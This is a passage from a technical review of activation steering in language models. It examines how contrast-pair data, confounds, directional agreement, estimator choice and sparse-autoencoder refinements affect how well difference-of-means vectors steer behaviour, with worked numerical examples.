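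*ROAST* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and estimates directions from responses that the model generates itself. It argues that examples unlike the model's own outputs lead to brittle steering. The risk-taking results partly support this argument, because vectors from the models' own choices changed behaviour about seven times as much as vectors from written instructions.

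These findings can all be true, because the two kinds of data have different weaknesses. Written pairs make it easier to control confounds, but the model may process text differently when reading it than when producing it. Using the model's own outputs avoids that problem, but the average also picks up whatever else tends to occur with the behaviour. One could combine the two approaches by having the model generate many responses to the same question and comparing only those of similar length and quality.

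### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering often changes behaviours the examples were not meant to include. In the risk-taking study, profiles of people with traits such as being outgoing or imaginative also made the models report more willingness to take risks, although the profiles never mentioned risk. The compassion method nearly tripled the length of responses, which is another case if the researchers didn't intend it.

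Some side effects appear only in longer conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards five concepts for 20 turns. With an ordinary difference of means, 36% of the first replies both showed the concept and were reasonably fluent. By the end only 10% did, because the model began repeating itself. The experiment doesn't show how much of this decline came from confounds and how much from steering the model constantly.

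A side effect can also be useful. Astra's edit was meant to improve Qwen's mathematics, but it raised the share of instructions the model followed on IFEval from 21% to 62%, presumably because the model had been looping on IFEval too.

Better examples can prevent a side effect only if it comes from the data, but a side effect may also arise because two behaviours overlap inside the model. Anderson and colleagues' vectors for power seeking and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.80, so moving activations 1 unit along either vector also moves them 0.8 units along the other. Some of this overlap could come from similar wording in the two datasets, and some could reflect how the model relates the two behaviours.

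A researcher can look for the cause of a side effect by rebuilding the vector from examples in which the second behaviour is equally common on both sides of the contrast. If the side effect disappears, it came from the data. If it remains, the model probably uses overlapping directions for the two behaviours, and the researcher has to decide whether to accept it.

### How to see what a vector contains

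The most direct check is to compare the steering vector with directions for suspected confounds. A direction for length, for example, is the mean activation for long answers minus the mean activation for short answers that are otherwise alike. The squared cosine similarity between this direction and the steering vector is the share of the steering vector's squared norm that lies along the length direction.

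The steering vector in the worked example with three-entry activations was (2, 1, 2), which has a norm of 3. If the direction for text length is (0, 0, 1), its cosine with the steering vector is 2/3, so it accounts for 4/9, or 44%, of the vector's squared norm. Removing that component leaves (2, 1, 0).

This share doesn't tell us how much of the steering effect depends on the confound, because a small component can have a large effect and a large one may have none. To find out, one has to steer with the cleaned vector and see how much of the effect remains, as Kocielnik and colleagues did. They also handled two complications that are easy to miss:

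- Confound directions often overlap. Subtracting each one separately would remove the shared part more than once, so they first converted the directions into a set at right angles to each other.
- Removing any set of directions might weaken a vector. They therefore compared the loss with the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

The comparison finds only confounds that someone has thought of, but reading steered outputs can reveal others. Ordinary prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a request for a recipe, help because the target behaviour is less likely to hide other changes. If a vector for politeness makes the recipe longer or adds references to office work, the training examples probably differed in length or topic. Whoever reads the outputs should also see unsteered outputs and outputs steered with random vectors, without knowing which is which, because it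 is easy to find a pattern in a few strange responses.

Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, translate the vector into words. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, used it in reverse on Qwen3 1.7B to compute steering vectors from a few words. This worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but the vectors were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words can't express. The lens may have the same limitation when used to read vectors, so it should show a topic such as health more clearly than a difference in how cautiously the examples were written.

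Some researchers instead train a second language model to describe activations in sentences. They insert the vector where the model would normally process a token and prompt the model to describe it. This could reveal confounds that nobody suspected, but the model may also produce a plausible description of a vector it can't interpret. A difference of means is especially difficult because it is the gap between two average activations and may not resemble any activation the model was trained on. Vectors with a planted topic would be a good test, since the right answer is known. Random vectors would show how often the model describes a meaning that isn't there.

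Even an accurate description of a vector's parts doesn't fully predict what the vector will do, so its effects still need to be tested. Hewitt found two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. These vectors, like Hewitt's four-task vector, came from gradient descent, so averaged vectors may combine more predictably.

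### Writing better contrast pairs

The two answers in a pair should respond to the same question and be similar in length, tone, format and vocabulary. Together, the pairs should cover the topics and kinds of prompt on which the researcher will use the vector.

One simple check for remaining differences is to try to guess the labels from surface features alone. If a rule based only on word count can separate the positive examples from the negative ones, length is a confound. The same test works with the first word of each answer or its most common words.

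Some confounds are hard to remove because they nearly always accompany the behaviour. For example, helpful answers usually propose doing something, while unhelpful ones often don't. It helps to add pairs that reverse the confound, such as sensible advice to wait paired with a harmful suggestion to act. If the confound is in the helpful answer in half the pairs and in the unhelpful answer in the other half, and is equally strong in both, its average difference is zero.

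Using several wordings should also help. Suppose vectors from different wordings have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and the parts specific to each wording are unrelated. A vector from one wording then has a cosine of about 0.55 with the part they all share, while the average over seven wordings has a cosine of about 0.87. Using seven times as many examples with the original wording would leave that wording's contribution unchanged. The benefit disappears if all the wordings share the same flaw, which is quite possible when one person or one language model writes them all.

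The examples should also resemble the behaviour the researcher wants to change. To change what a model does, it is safer to start from examples of decisions than from descriptions of a personality, and to use more than one kind of decision. The risk-taking vectors built from one game hardly worked on the other, even though both games were designed to measure the same trait.

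## What if the behaviour has no single direction?

If different examples of a behaviour move a model's activations in different directions, the average direction may match none of them. That average can be estimated accurately, so that more examples would barely change it, and still steer the model poorly. Steering tends to work poorly for behaviours whose activation differences vary in direction, though the lack of a single direction is only one possible reason.

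### When the average matches no example

Suppose half of the activation differences are (1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1), forming two clusters at right angles. Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), lies 45 degrees from each cluster and is about 0.71 times as long as a single difference. Adding it once moves an activation half the intended distance along its own cluster's direction and the same distance along the other's. Doubling the strength covers the full distance but also doubles the unwanted movement. With k equal clusters at right angles to one another, the cosine between the mean and each cluster is 1/√k.

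Other angles and unequal clusters can make the average align even less well with a cluster. The table shows the cosine between the average and each cluster when all differences have the same length.

| Angle between clusters | Two equal clusters | Larger cluster (80% of pairs) | Smaller cluster (20% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.97 | −0.28 |
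| 150° | 0.26 | 0.99 | −0.78 |

At 120 degrees or more, the average points away from the smaller cluster, so steering moves that cluster's activations backwards. Anti-steerable examples could therefore arise even with correct labels, no confounds and unlimited data.

A random split-half check would miss this problem, as it would miss a confound. The cosines between individual differences can reveal it. In the right-angle example, about half of them are 1 and half are 0, whereas random variation around one direction would give values with a single peak. In real data, variation between pairs may be large enough to blur the two peaks into one.

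### Two predictors of steerability

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour steers. One is directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity between the difference dᵢ for each pair and the steering vector v:

A = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ · v) / (|dᵢ| |v|)

They ranked their 36 behaviours by steerability on Llama 2 7B and compared groups of six.

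| Steerability rank | Directional agreement | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (easiest to steer) | 0.48 | 61° |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 65° |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 70° |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 73° |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 75° |
| 31–36 (hardest to steer) | 0.19 | 79° |

Across the 36 behaviours, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average steering effect and −0.78 with the fraction of anti-steerable examples.

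Agreement is low even for the easiest behaviours. If equal clusters at right angles were the only cause, an agreement of 0.48 would require about four clusters, and 0.19 would require about 28. The differences for the hardest behaviours are therefore probably scattered over many directions. Some of that scatter may reflect different ways of representing the behaviour, and some may come from the particular questions rather than the behaviour.

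Separability (d′) measures how far apart the positive and negative activations are along v:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻) / 2)

The means and variances are those of the activations' positions along v. In the worked example with four questions, the two means are 7.3 and 4.3, and d′ is about 1.3. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the means at d′ = 2, and 2% at d′ = 4. Braun found a rank correlation of 0.71 between d′ and agreement, and d′ also correlated significantly with the steering effect and the fraction of anti-steerable examples.

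These measures plausibly predict steerability because a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. When the differences point in similar directions, that shift resembles the change each example needs. When the two groups are far apart along v, an activation's position along v is a good guide to which answer the model is representing, so moving it should change the answer, but if the groups overlap, the same position can occur with either answer.

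Either measure can be misleading on its own. Suppose the negative activations for three questions lie at 0, 10 and 20 along v, and the positive ones at 3, 13 and 23. Every pair differs by exactly 3, so agreement can be perfect, yet d′ is only 0.37 because the questions are so spread out. Two clusters at right angles can instead give a high d′ despite weaker agreement. If all the negative activations are at one point, the positive ones all have the same position along v, so d′ is infinite even though v matches neither cluster.

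### Why direction matters more than length

A fixed vector could also fail because examples need pushes of very different sizes. Braun checked this by measuring the lengths of the individual differences. For all 36 behaviours, the lengths formed a single, roughly bell-shaped peak. Behaviours that were easier to steer had somewhat longer differences and a wider spread of lengths, but the spread relative to the average length was about the same for easy and hard behaviours. Uneven lengths therefore don't explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. This result doesn't rule out clusters, since two clusters of differences can point at right angles to each other and have the same lengths.

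Errors in direction also do more harm than errors in length. A push in the right direction that is 30% too short leaves 30% of the distance to the target, while a push of the right length that is 60 degrees off leaves the activation as far from the target as it was before.

The easiest behaviours steer well, even though adding their vector once leaves an activation about 88% as far from its positive counterpart as before. Their vectors are about half as long as a typical difference and have a cosine of 0.48 with it. For the hardest behaviours, the remaining distance is about 98% of the original. An activation evidently doesn't need to reach its positive counterpart for steering to work, so much of each difference must be irrelevant to the answer.

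### How far to trust the predictors

The correlations come from one model, one layer and one kind of multiple-choice test. With 36 independent behaviours, a rank correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87. But five of the datasets concern self-awareness and three concern coordination with other AIs or copies of the model, so the behaviours aren't fully independent and the true interval is probably wider.

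Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, provide a broader test, with 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The datasets cover personality, truthfulness and safety. Alongside directional agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (trace(Σ⁺) + trace(Σ⁻))

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations. This is similar to d′, but it counts variation in every direction, not just along v. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 on the six models, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but by rank correlation, agreement was slightly ahead on all six.

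So the relationship isn't limited to Llama 2. However, the analysis treated every combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation, even though neighbouring layers give similar results. Controlling for the dataset reduced the rank correlation to 0.56 for both predictors. A measure of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted steerability only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. This counts somewhat against the idea that behaviours are hard to steer simply because they are spread over more directions, although the measure also includes variation unrelated to the behaviour.

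Part of the correlation may be mechanical. Disagreement between examples shortens the averaged vector, and both teams steered with the vector at its raw length, so a behaviour with low agreement gets a smaller push at the same strength. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also predicted the fraction of anti-steerable examples, and for small pushes a vector's length doesn't affect whether it moves an answer the right way or the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found that, on the personality datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than |v|² or the variance alone, except on Qwen 3 4B.

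An experiment to find out what the ratio detects used artificial activations with a known target direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched that direction. But the experiment assumes both that the target has a single direction and that the averaged vector misses it only because of sampling error. With hundreds of real contrast pairs, sampling error is usually small, so the result doesn't explain why some behaviours steer badly even when the average is precise.

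Braun's comparison of prompts comes closer to a causal test. Instructions increased agreement without improving steering overall, so agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours with the same kind of prompt, but rewording the prompts to raise it doesn't necessarily improve steering. Braun suggests that agreement and steerability may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, which nobody can yet observe directly.

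The predictors may still save time. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′ reliably identifies the best layer for steering, so it could replace a long search.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

A behaviour can also have many directions that all work, as Braun's vectors from different kinds of prompt suggest. When the 36 behaviours were ranked by steering effect, the rankings for different kinds of prompt often had correlations above 0.8. The correlations for individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative, so whether a question is anti-steerable depends partly on the vector used.

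Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine a unique steering vector. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately αJv. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

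J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If the later layers ignore a direction v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect. For example, if they ignored the third entry of a three-entry activation, (2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 50) would steer identically, though their cosine similarity is only 0.70.

The argument is sound but limited. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may affect another, and the approximation gets worse as the push gets larger. The proof also requires that a vector like v₀ exists. As evidence that it does, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which directions affect the output. They also used only 200 prompts with one activation each, which can't reveal more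 than 199 dimensions of variation in any model.

They then tested the idea on both models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each vector from 50 contrast pairs, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the steered text for the trait. They measured the change in Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The change averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

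However, the random vectors had a length of 1, so they barely changed any steering vector that was much longer. In another test, the researchers gave the sideways vector and the steering vector equal lengths and measured how much each changed the next-token logits. The sideways vector changed them 0.85 to 1.05 times as much as the steering vector on Qwen, and 0.54 to 0.84 times as much on Llama. The sideways vectors therefore affected the output, even if they did not change the trait.

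Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a sideways vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. On Qwen, the change was about 0.7 times as large. But replacement removes the steering vector's effect and also adds the random vector's. If those two effects are equally strong and unrelated, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the comparison is not evidence that the sideways vectors had an unusually small effect.

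The researchers also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two steered models' trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The test only compares the steered models with each other, so two vectors that both had little effect would also pass. On another set of prompts, adding a sideways vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by as much as 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

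These results are far from showing that the different vectors are interchangeable. But if even a few different directions produce the same behaviour, successful steering doesn't show which of them the model normally uses, or that a vector for honesty represents honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this limits how the vectors can be interpreted and that steering can still work.

Shukla reaches a similar conclusion in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, using sparse autoencoders. For 950 concepts on a small Gemma 2 model, Shukla checked whether a steering vector's 20 strongest dictionary entries included the one for the intended concept. They did at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. However, the problem could be the dictionary rather than the vectors.

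### One vector, several behaviours

Hewitt's November 2026 experiments concern the opposite case, in which one direction has several meanings. They test whether a longer vector means more of the same feature and whether adding two vectors combines their features, two ideas often included in the linear representation hypothesis.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make example responses for a task more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. One vector produced a different task at each of four strengths, such as writing with negative sentiment, so a single direction does not always correspond to a single behaviour. The sum of two vectors steered the model towards an unrelated third task, so adding vectors does not always combine their effects.

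This is possible because the layers after the steering point aren't linear. Suppose s is the strength along some direction, and three simple neurons combine to compute

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

The result is 0 up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, and is 0 again from s = 3 on. A network with several such groups of neurons could respond differently to the same direction at each strength.

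The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. Gradient descent could adjust every entry of the vector to produce this result. Averaging contrast pairs does not optimize for it, though an averaged vector could still produce it by chance.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair reply to a general claim about directions. For someone who uses averaged vectors, though, it is more useful to know how often they fail in this way, which can be measured without defining "natural". Researchers could vary the strength of many averaged vectors, add them in pairs, and count how often an unrelated behaviour appears.

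Until someone does this, a test at one strength is weak evidence about a vector's effect at a much higher strength, and separate tests of two vectors are weak evidence about the effect of their sum. Averaged vectors also don't always scale neatly. For example, Raj's hallucination vector had the same effect in both directions.

### Which linear claims survive

Hewitt agrees that linear probes and additive steering work well and that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure, but disputes how much these successes prove.

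The same steering vector can move many different prompts towards the same behaviour, which is evidence of shared linear structure, at least for behaviours that can be steered reliably. It is stronger evidence than the fact that the effects of small pushes scale and add up, which would happen in almost any network because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances.

Braun found that linear probes could separate the positive and negative activations almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. But 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels, and Braun trained and evaluated the probes on the same activations. Accuracy on new examples is stronger evidence that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but it doesn't show that adding a vector will change the behaviour.

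Some concepts need more than one dimension, like the ring of weekdays that Hewitt cites from Engels and colleagues (2025). Averaging can still produce a vector for a single day, since the mean activation for Tuesday minus the mean for all days points towards Tuesday. But it fails when the aim is to move any day forward by one. The seven differences between each day and the next have equal lengths and point in evenly spaced directions, so they average to zero. A rotation could move every day forward by one, but no fixed vector can.

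Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes a more general account of why the same vector works on one example and fails on another. It replaces the single direction with a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it. The plane has sensitive and insensitive sectors, so steering success is affected by an example's position around the axis as well as along it.

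The linear representation hypothesis is really several claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

| Claim | Current standing |
|---|---|
| Every feature is a single direction | Refuted, for example by the ring of weekdays |
| Some features are single directions | Plausible, but very hard to refute |
| Directions always scale and add without changing meaning | Refuted as a general rule, though often a good approximation for small pushes |
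| Many behaviours have a direction that shifts them on average | Well supported, mostly by multiple-choice tests |
| A vector that steers a behaviour is the model's own representation of it | Not established by steering alone |

A researcher can test whether one direction is enough for a particular behaviour by grouping the activation differences by direction, building a vector from each group, and using it to steer new examples that belong to the same group. If these vectors clearly beat the overall average at the same length and strength, the behaviour probably has several directions, as seems to happen in some image tasks. A method that chooses a direction for each input might do better in that case. The comparison should include vectors from random groups of the same size, and the researcher has to assign new examples to groups without looking at how they respond to steering.

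## Do other estimators or clean-up methods give a better direction?

The difference of means usually steers better than a direction taken from a linear probe, and some clean-up methods improve it further. The largest well-tested gain comes from removing directions along which examples of other concepts also vary. Filtering with sparse autoencoders has given smaller or less certain gains. A written prompt still scores higher than any of these vectors at getting a model to write about a given concept.

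### A good classifier can steer badly

Researchers have several other ways to get a direction from positive and negative examples:

- Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations, or of activation differences, varies most.
- A logistic probe is a linear classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation, and the weights form a direction.
- Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of S, the covariance within each group: w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).
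- Gradient descent can adjust a vector directly until the model's output changes as intended.

The probe and the discriminant both look for the direction that best separates the two groups. To see why this can be a poor direction for steering, suppose an activation has only two entries. The formality of the text, which varies equally in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, adds three times its value to the first entry and its value to the second. The target behaviour adds 2 to the first entry, which also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The difference of means is then (2, 0), and

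S = ((10, 3), (3, 1))

S⁻¹ = ((1, −3), (−3, 10))

w = S⁻¹(2, 0) = (2, −6)

w is the better classifier. The groups are 2 standard deviations apart along w, so if the variation follows bell curves, a threshold halfway between them classifies 84% of examples correctly. Along (2, 0) they are 0.63 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is 62%. w does better because it uses the second entry to estimate how formal the text is, and subtracts the effect of formality from the first.

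For steering, however, adding (2, 0) turns the negative distribution into exactly the positive one. Adding (2, −6) also raises the first entry by 2, but it lowers the second by six standard deviations, which takes the activation far outside its normal range.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, citing earlier work on brain imaging. The encoder's weights detect a feature well but don't necessarily point in the feature's direction, so Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the decoder's directions.

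Linear discriminant analysis also needs an estimate of S. For 4,096 dimensions, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from a few hundred examples can't be inverted. The usual fix is to add a constant γ to each diagonal entry. In the example, this makes w proportional to (1 + γ, −3), whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.32 at γ = 0, 0.55 at γ = 1 and 0.96 at γ = 10. The larger γ has to be, the closer w gets to the direction of the difference of means. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the two directions coincide when the activations vary equally in every direction.

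### A worst-case argument for the difference of means

How well a direction steers depends on how the later layers use the activation, which we usually don't know. A push along (2, 0) is about three times as effective as an equally long push along w if those layers determine the behaviour from the first entry alone, but only about a third as effective if they use the classifier's weights.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that the difference of means is the safest choice under this uncertainty. In a simplified form of the argument, the later layers compute a reading u · x with unknown weights u, and we know only that this reading is higher on average for positive examples. Then u · μ⁺ > u · μ⁻, so

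u · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) > 0

Adding m = μ⁺ − μ⁻ therefore raises the reading for any weights u that give a higher average reading on positive examples. No other direction guarantees this. For any vector v that points in a different direction, the weights u = m/|m| − v/|v| give a higher average reading on positive examples, but adding v lowers that reading. In the example, weights of (1, 1) make the average reading 2 higher on positive examples, but adding (2, −6) lowers the reading by 4.

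The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and only for linear readings. It also holds only when m is computed from the true means, so adding an estimate of m that has sampling error can lower a reading whose weights are almost at right angles to m. The guarantee applies to confounds too, so if a topic is more common in the positive examples, adding m also raises every linear reading of that topic.

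Belrose was explaining a result from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who studied how models represent true and false statements. They found that the difference of means classified statements about as well as other linear methods, but affected the model's output more when used to change the activations.

### How the estimators compare in practice

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. At detecting concepts in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a logistic probe scored 0.940 and the difference of means 0.942. Steering was scored from 0 to 2, combining concept, instruction-following and fluency. On that scale, the probe scored 0.098, the difference of means 0.239, directions from sparse autoencoders 0.165, and prompting 0.894.

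The difference of means beat the probe in AxBench but was still a weak method. One reason may be that AxBench averages activations over all the tokens of finished texts, which Ye and colleagues found to be a poor source for steering vectors. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent steered better, though not as well as prompting. Training takes more computation than averaging and can produce directions with unexpected effects, as in Hewitt's experiments.

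*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared estimators on Llama 3 8B, using only 50 contrast pairs for each of five behaviours. The table shows average results on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Responses showing the behaviour |
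|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Principal component of paired differences | 38.8% |
| Linear probe | 39.6% |
| Principal component of positive activations | 40.8% |
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.4% |

The difference of means beat the best principal component, but three quarters of its lead came from sycophancy, which it raised from 2% to 20%. On corrigibility, it scored slightly below the unsteered model.

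Principal components do better than the difference of means in some tests. Xenos and colleagues used several principal components of the target concept's activations and scored 0.49 on AxBench with Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.41 for the difference of means. On Gemma 2 9B, principal components scored higher on AxBench and truthfulness but lower on personality and emotion. So the evidence against probes is more consistent than the evidence against principal components.

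### What the repairs try to fix

The repairs address different faults, and some need much more than the contrast pairs.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | What it needs | Extra work as the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering through a sparse autoencoder | Small chance differences | An autoencoder for that model and layer | None |
| Subtracting and adding dictionary entries | Irrelevant or missing features | The same, plus a description of each entry and a judge model | None |
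| Splitting the vector | Several concepts in one vector | Thousands of examples and many calls to a judge model | None |
| Contrastive projection | Variation shared with other concepts | Examples of perhaps 5–10 other concepts | None |
| Steering in a larger, non-linear space | Differences that don't affect the mean | A large random matrix | Two large matrix multiplications per token and layer |
| A direction for each input | Several directions for one behaviour | Clusters of activations at each attention head | A choice of direction at each steered head |

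Robust means, which Anderson and colleagues tested against corrupted data, deal with wrong examples and could come before any of these.

### Filtering out small differences

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder before averaging. They rebuild it from only the k dictionary entries whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and then compute the difference of means as usual.

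Because the decoder is linear, we can write down what this does to the vector. Let Δⱼ be the difference in the average strength of entry j, dⱼ its direction, and e the difference in the average reconstruction error. Then

ordinary vector = Σ Δⱼdⱼ + e, over all entries

filtered vector = Σ Δⱼdⱼ + e, over the k entries with the largest |Δⱼ|

Filtering therefore removes the smallest terms. That should help against sampling error, which gives many irrelevant entries a small difference by chance. But it won't remove a strong confound, because a topic that differs a lot between the groups will be among the largest terms. It also won't remove anything in e.

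Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts each. They measured how many percentage points steering added to the share of responses that showed the behaviour. The table averages this over the six behaviours.

| Entries kept, out of 131,072 | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
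| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering generally helps both the difference of means and probes, but for each behaviour they compare the unfiltered vector with the best of four filtered ones, each with a different k. Because the results are noisy, picking the best of four favours filtering. When k is the same for all behaviours, filtering improves the difference of means by at most 3.7 percentage points, or 11 responses out of 300, and filtered probes did worse than unfiltered ones at every k.

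Amplifying the discarded entries instead of removing them mostly weakened steering, so those entries can do harm if they are large enough. But sampling error is usually small with a few hundred contrast pairs, so this filter has little to remove. The experiment also steered at layer 25 of 32, much deeper than the layers that worked best for Raj on Llama models, and the gain might differ at a better layer.

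### Removing irrelevant entries and adding missing ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues select dictionary entries by meaning instead of size. They give GPT-4o-mini a description of each entry that is more active on the positive examples, and ask whether it relates to the behaviour. By this test, more than 93% of the entries in their vectors were irrelevant, and the vectors included only 42% of the relevant entries. The refined vector is

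v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise is a weighted average of the irrelevant directions and v_useful is the average of relevant directions that the contrast pairs had missed.

In the test with 50 contrast pairs per behaviour, the refined vector averaged 56.4%, compared with 45.6% for the plain difference of means. It was ahead on all five behaviours, by 8 to 14 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. However, the method has four settings to tune for each behaviour, and this tuning may account for part of the gain.

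A weakness of the v_noise formula is that it weights each irrelevant entry by its average strength on the positive examples rather than by the difference between the groups. An entry that averages 10.1 on positive examples and 10.0 on negative ones contributes only 0.1 to v but gets a large weight in v_noise. Subtracting v_noise can then push the model away from a feature that v barely affected. The method also can't correct irrelevant features that are less active on positive examples, because it only includes entries that are more active on them.

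Both parts of the method depend on accurate descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels make sparse autoencoders look much better at steering. They labelled dictionary entries with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, by checking whether each entry was active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each entry. On Gemma 2 9B, for several of the forums, the entries they selected steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline.

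This only partly answers AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from dictionary entries that matched a tag well. Someone who wants to reduce sycophancy has to start from the behaviour, and if the dictionary has no good entry for it, v_useful will contain only loosely related features.

### Can a sparse autoencoder read a steering vector?

The two methods above encode the activations first and subtract afterwards. Mayne and colleagues warned in 2024 that the simpler approach, feeding the finished steering vector to the autoencoder and reading off its features, can give misleading results for two reasons. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lies outside the data on which the autoencoder was trained. The usual encoders also produce only feature strengths of zero or more, so they can't represent a feature that the vector reduces.

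Suppose positive answers average 3 for caution and 1 for humour, and negative answers average 1 and 4. The steering vector then adds 2 units of caution and removes 3 of humour. An encoder of this kind can represent the added caution, but it has to set the humour entry to zero or approximate the reduction with unrelated entries. This could also partly explain why Shukla so rarely found the intended concept among a steering vector's strongest dictionary entries.

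Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid both problems by training a small autoencoder on the activation differences. It has 16 entries, about four of them active at a time, and rebuilds each difference as a sum of entries with positive weights. A feature that the vector reduces can have its own entry pointing the opposite way. To find out what an entry means, they steer the model with it and have a judge model describe the change.

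They applied this to the vector for medical content, using 8,192 medical texts and as many general ones. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the method split the vector into four usable parts, which made the model write about cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

To measure how consistent a vector's effect was, they had a judge model name the main concept steering added to each of 128 responses, then computed the average similarity between these names. Across two models, with two layers tested in each, the full vector scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and the parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. A narrow vector naturally scores higher on this measure, so the result shows that the parts are more specific, but not necessarily better for steering. Some of the gain also came from the filter that chose which parts to keep.

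Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, did about as well on this measure without training an autoencoder. Its parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.55, beating the autoencoder's in three of the four settings. However, the two methods found different concepts, and only the autoencoder kept finding finer distinctions with more than 16 entries. Hiramatsu and colleagues also stress that there is no single correct way to split the vector, because the parts depend on the data, the random starting values and the number of entries.

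### Removing variation shared with other concepts

Xenos and colleagues look for directions along which the target concept stands out and other concepts do not. They start from the same uncorrected vector as in the planted-topic test, δ = μ_t − μ_G, where μ_t is the target's mean and μ_G is the grand mean over all concepts. For each concept c, they then compute the matrix

S_c = average of (x − μ_G)(x − μ_G)ᵀ over that concept's activations

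For a direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of these activations from the grand mean along w. The aim is to find k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix W, that make this large for the target and small for the others:

maximise trace(WᵀAW), where A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The number r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. The exact solution is the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, where an eigenvector is a direction that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The final steering vector, v = WWᵀδ, is the part of δ that lies in the space these eigenvectors span.

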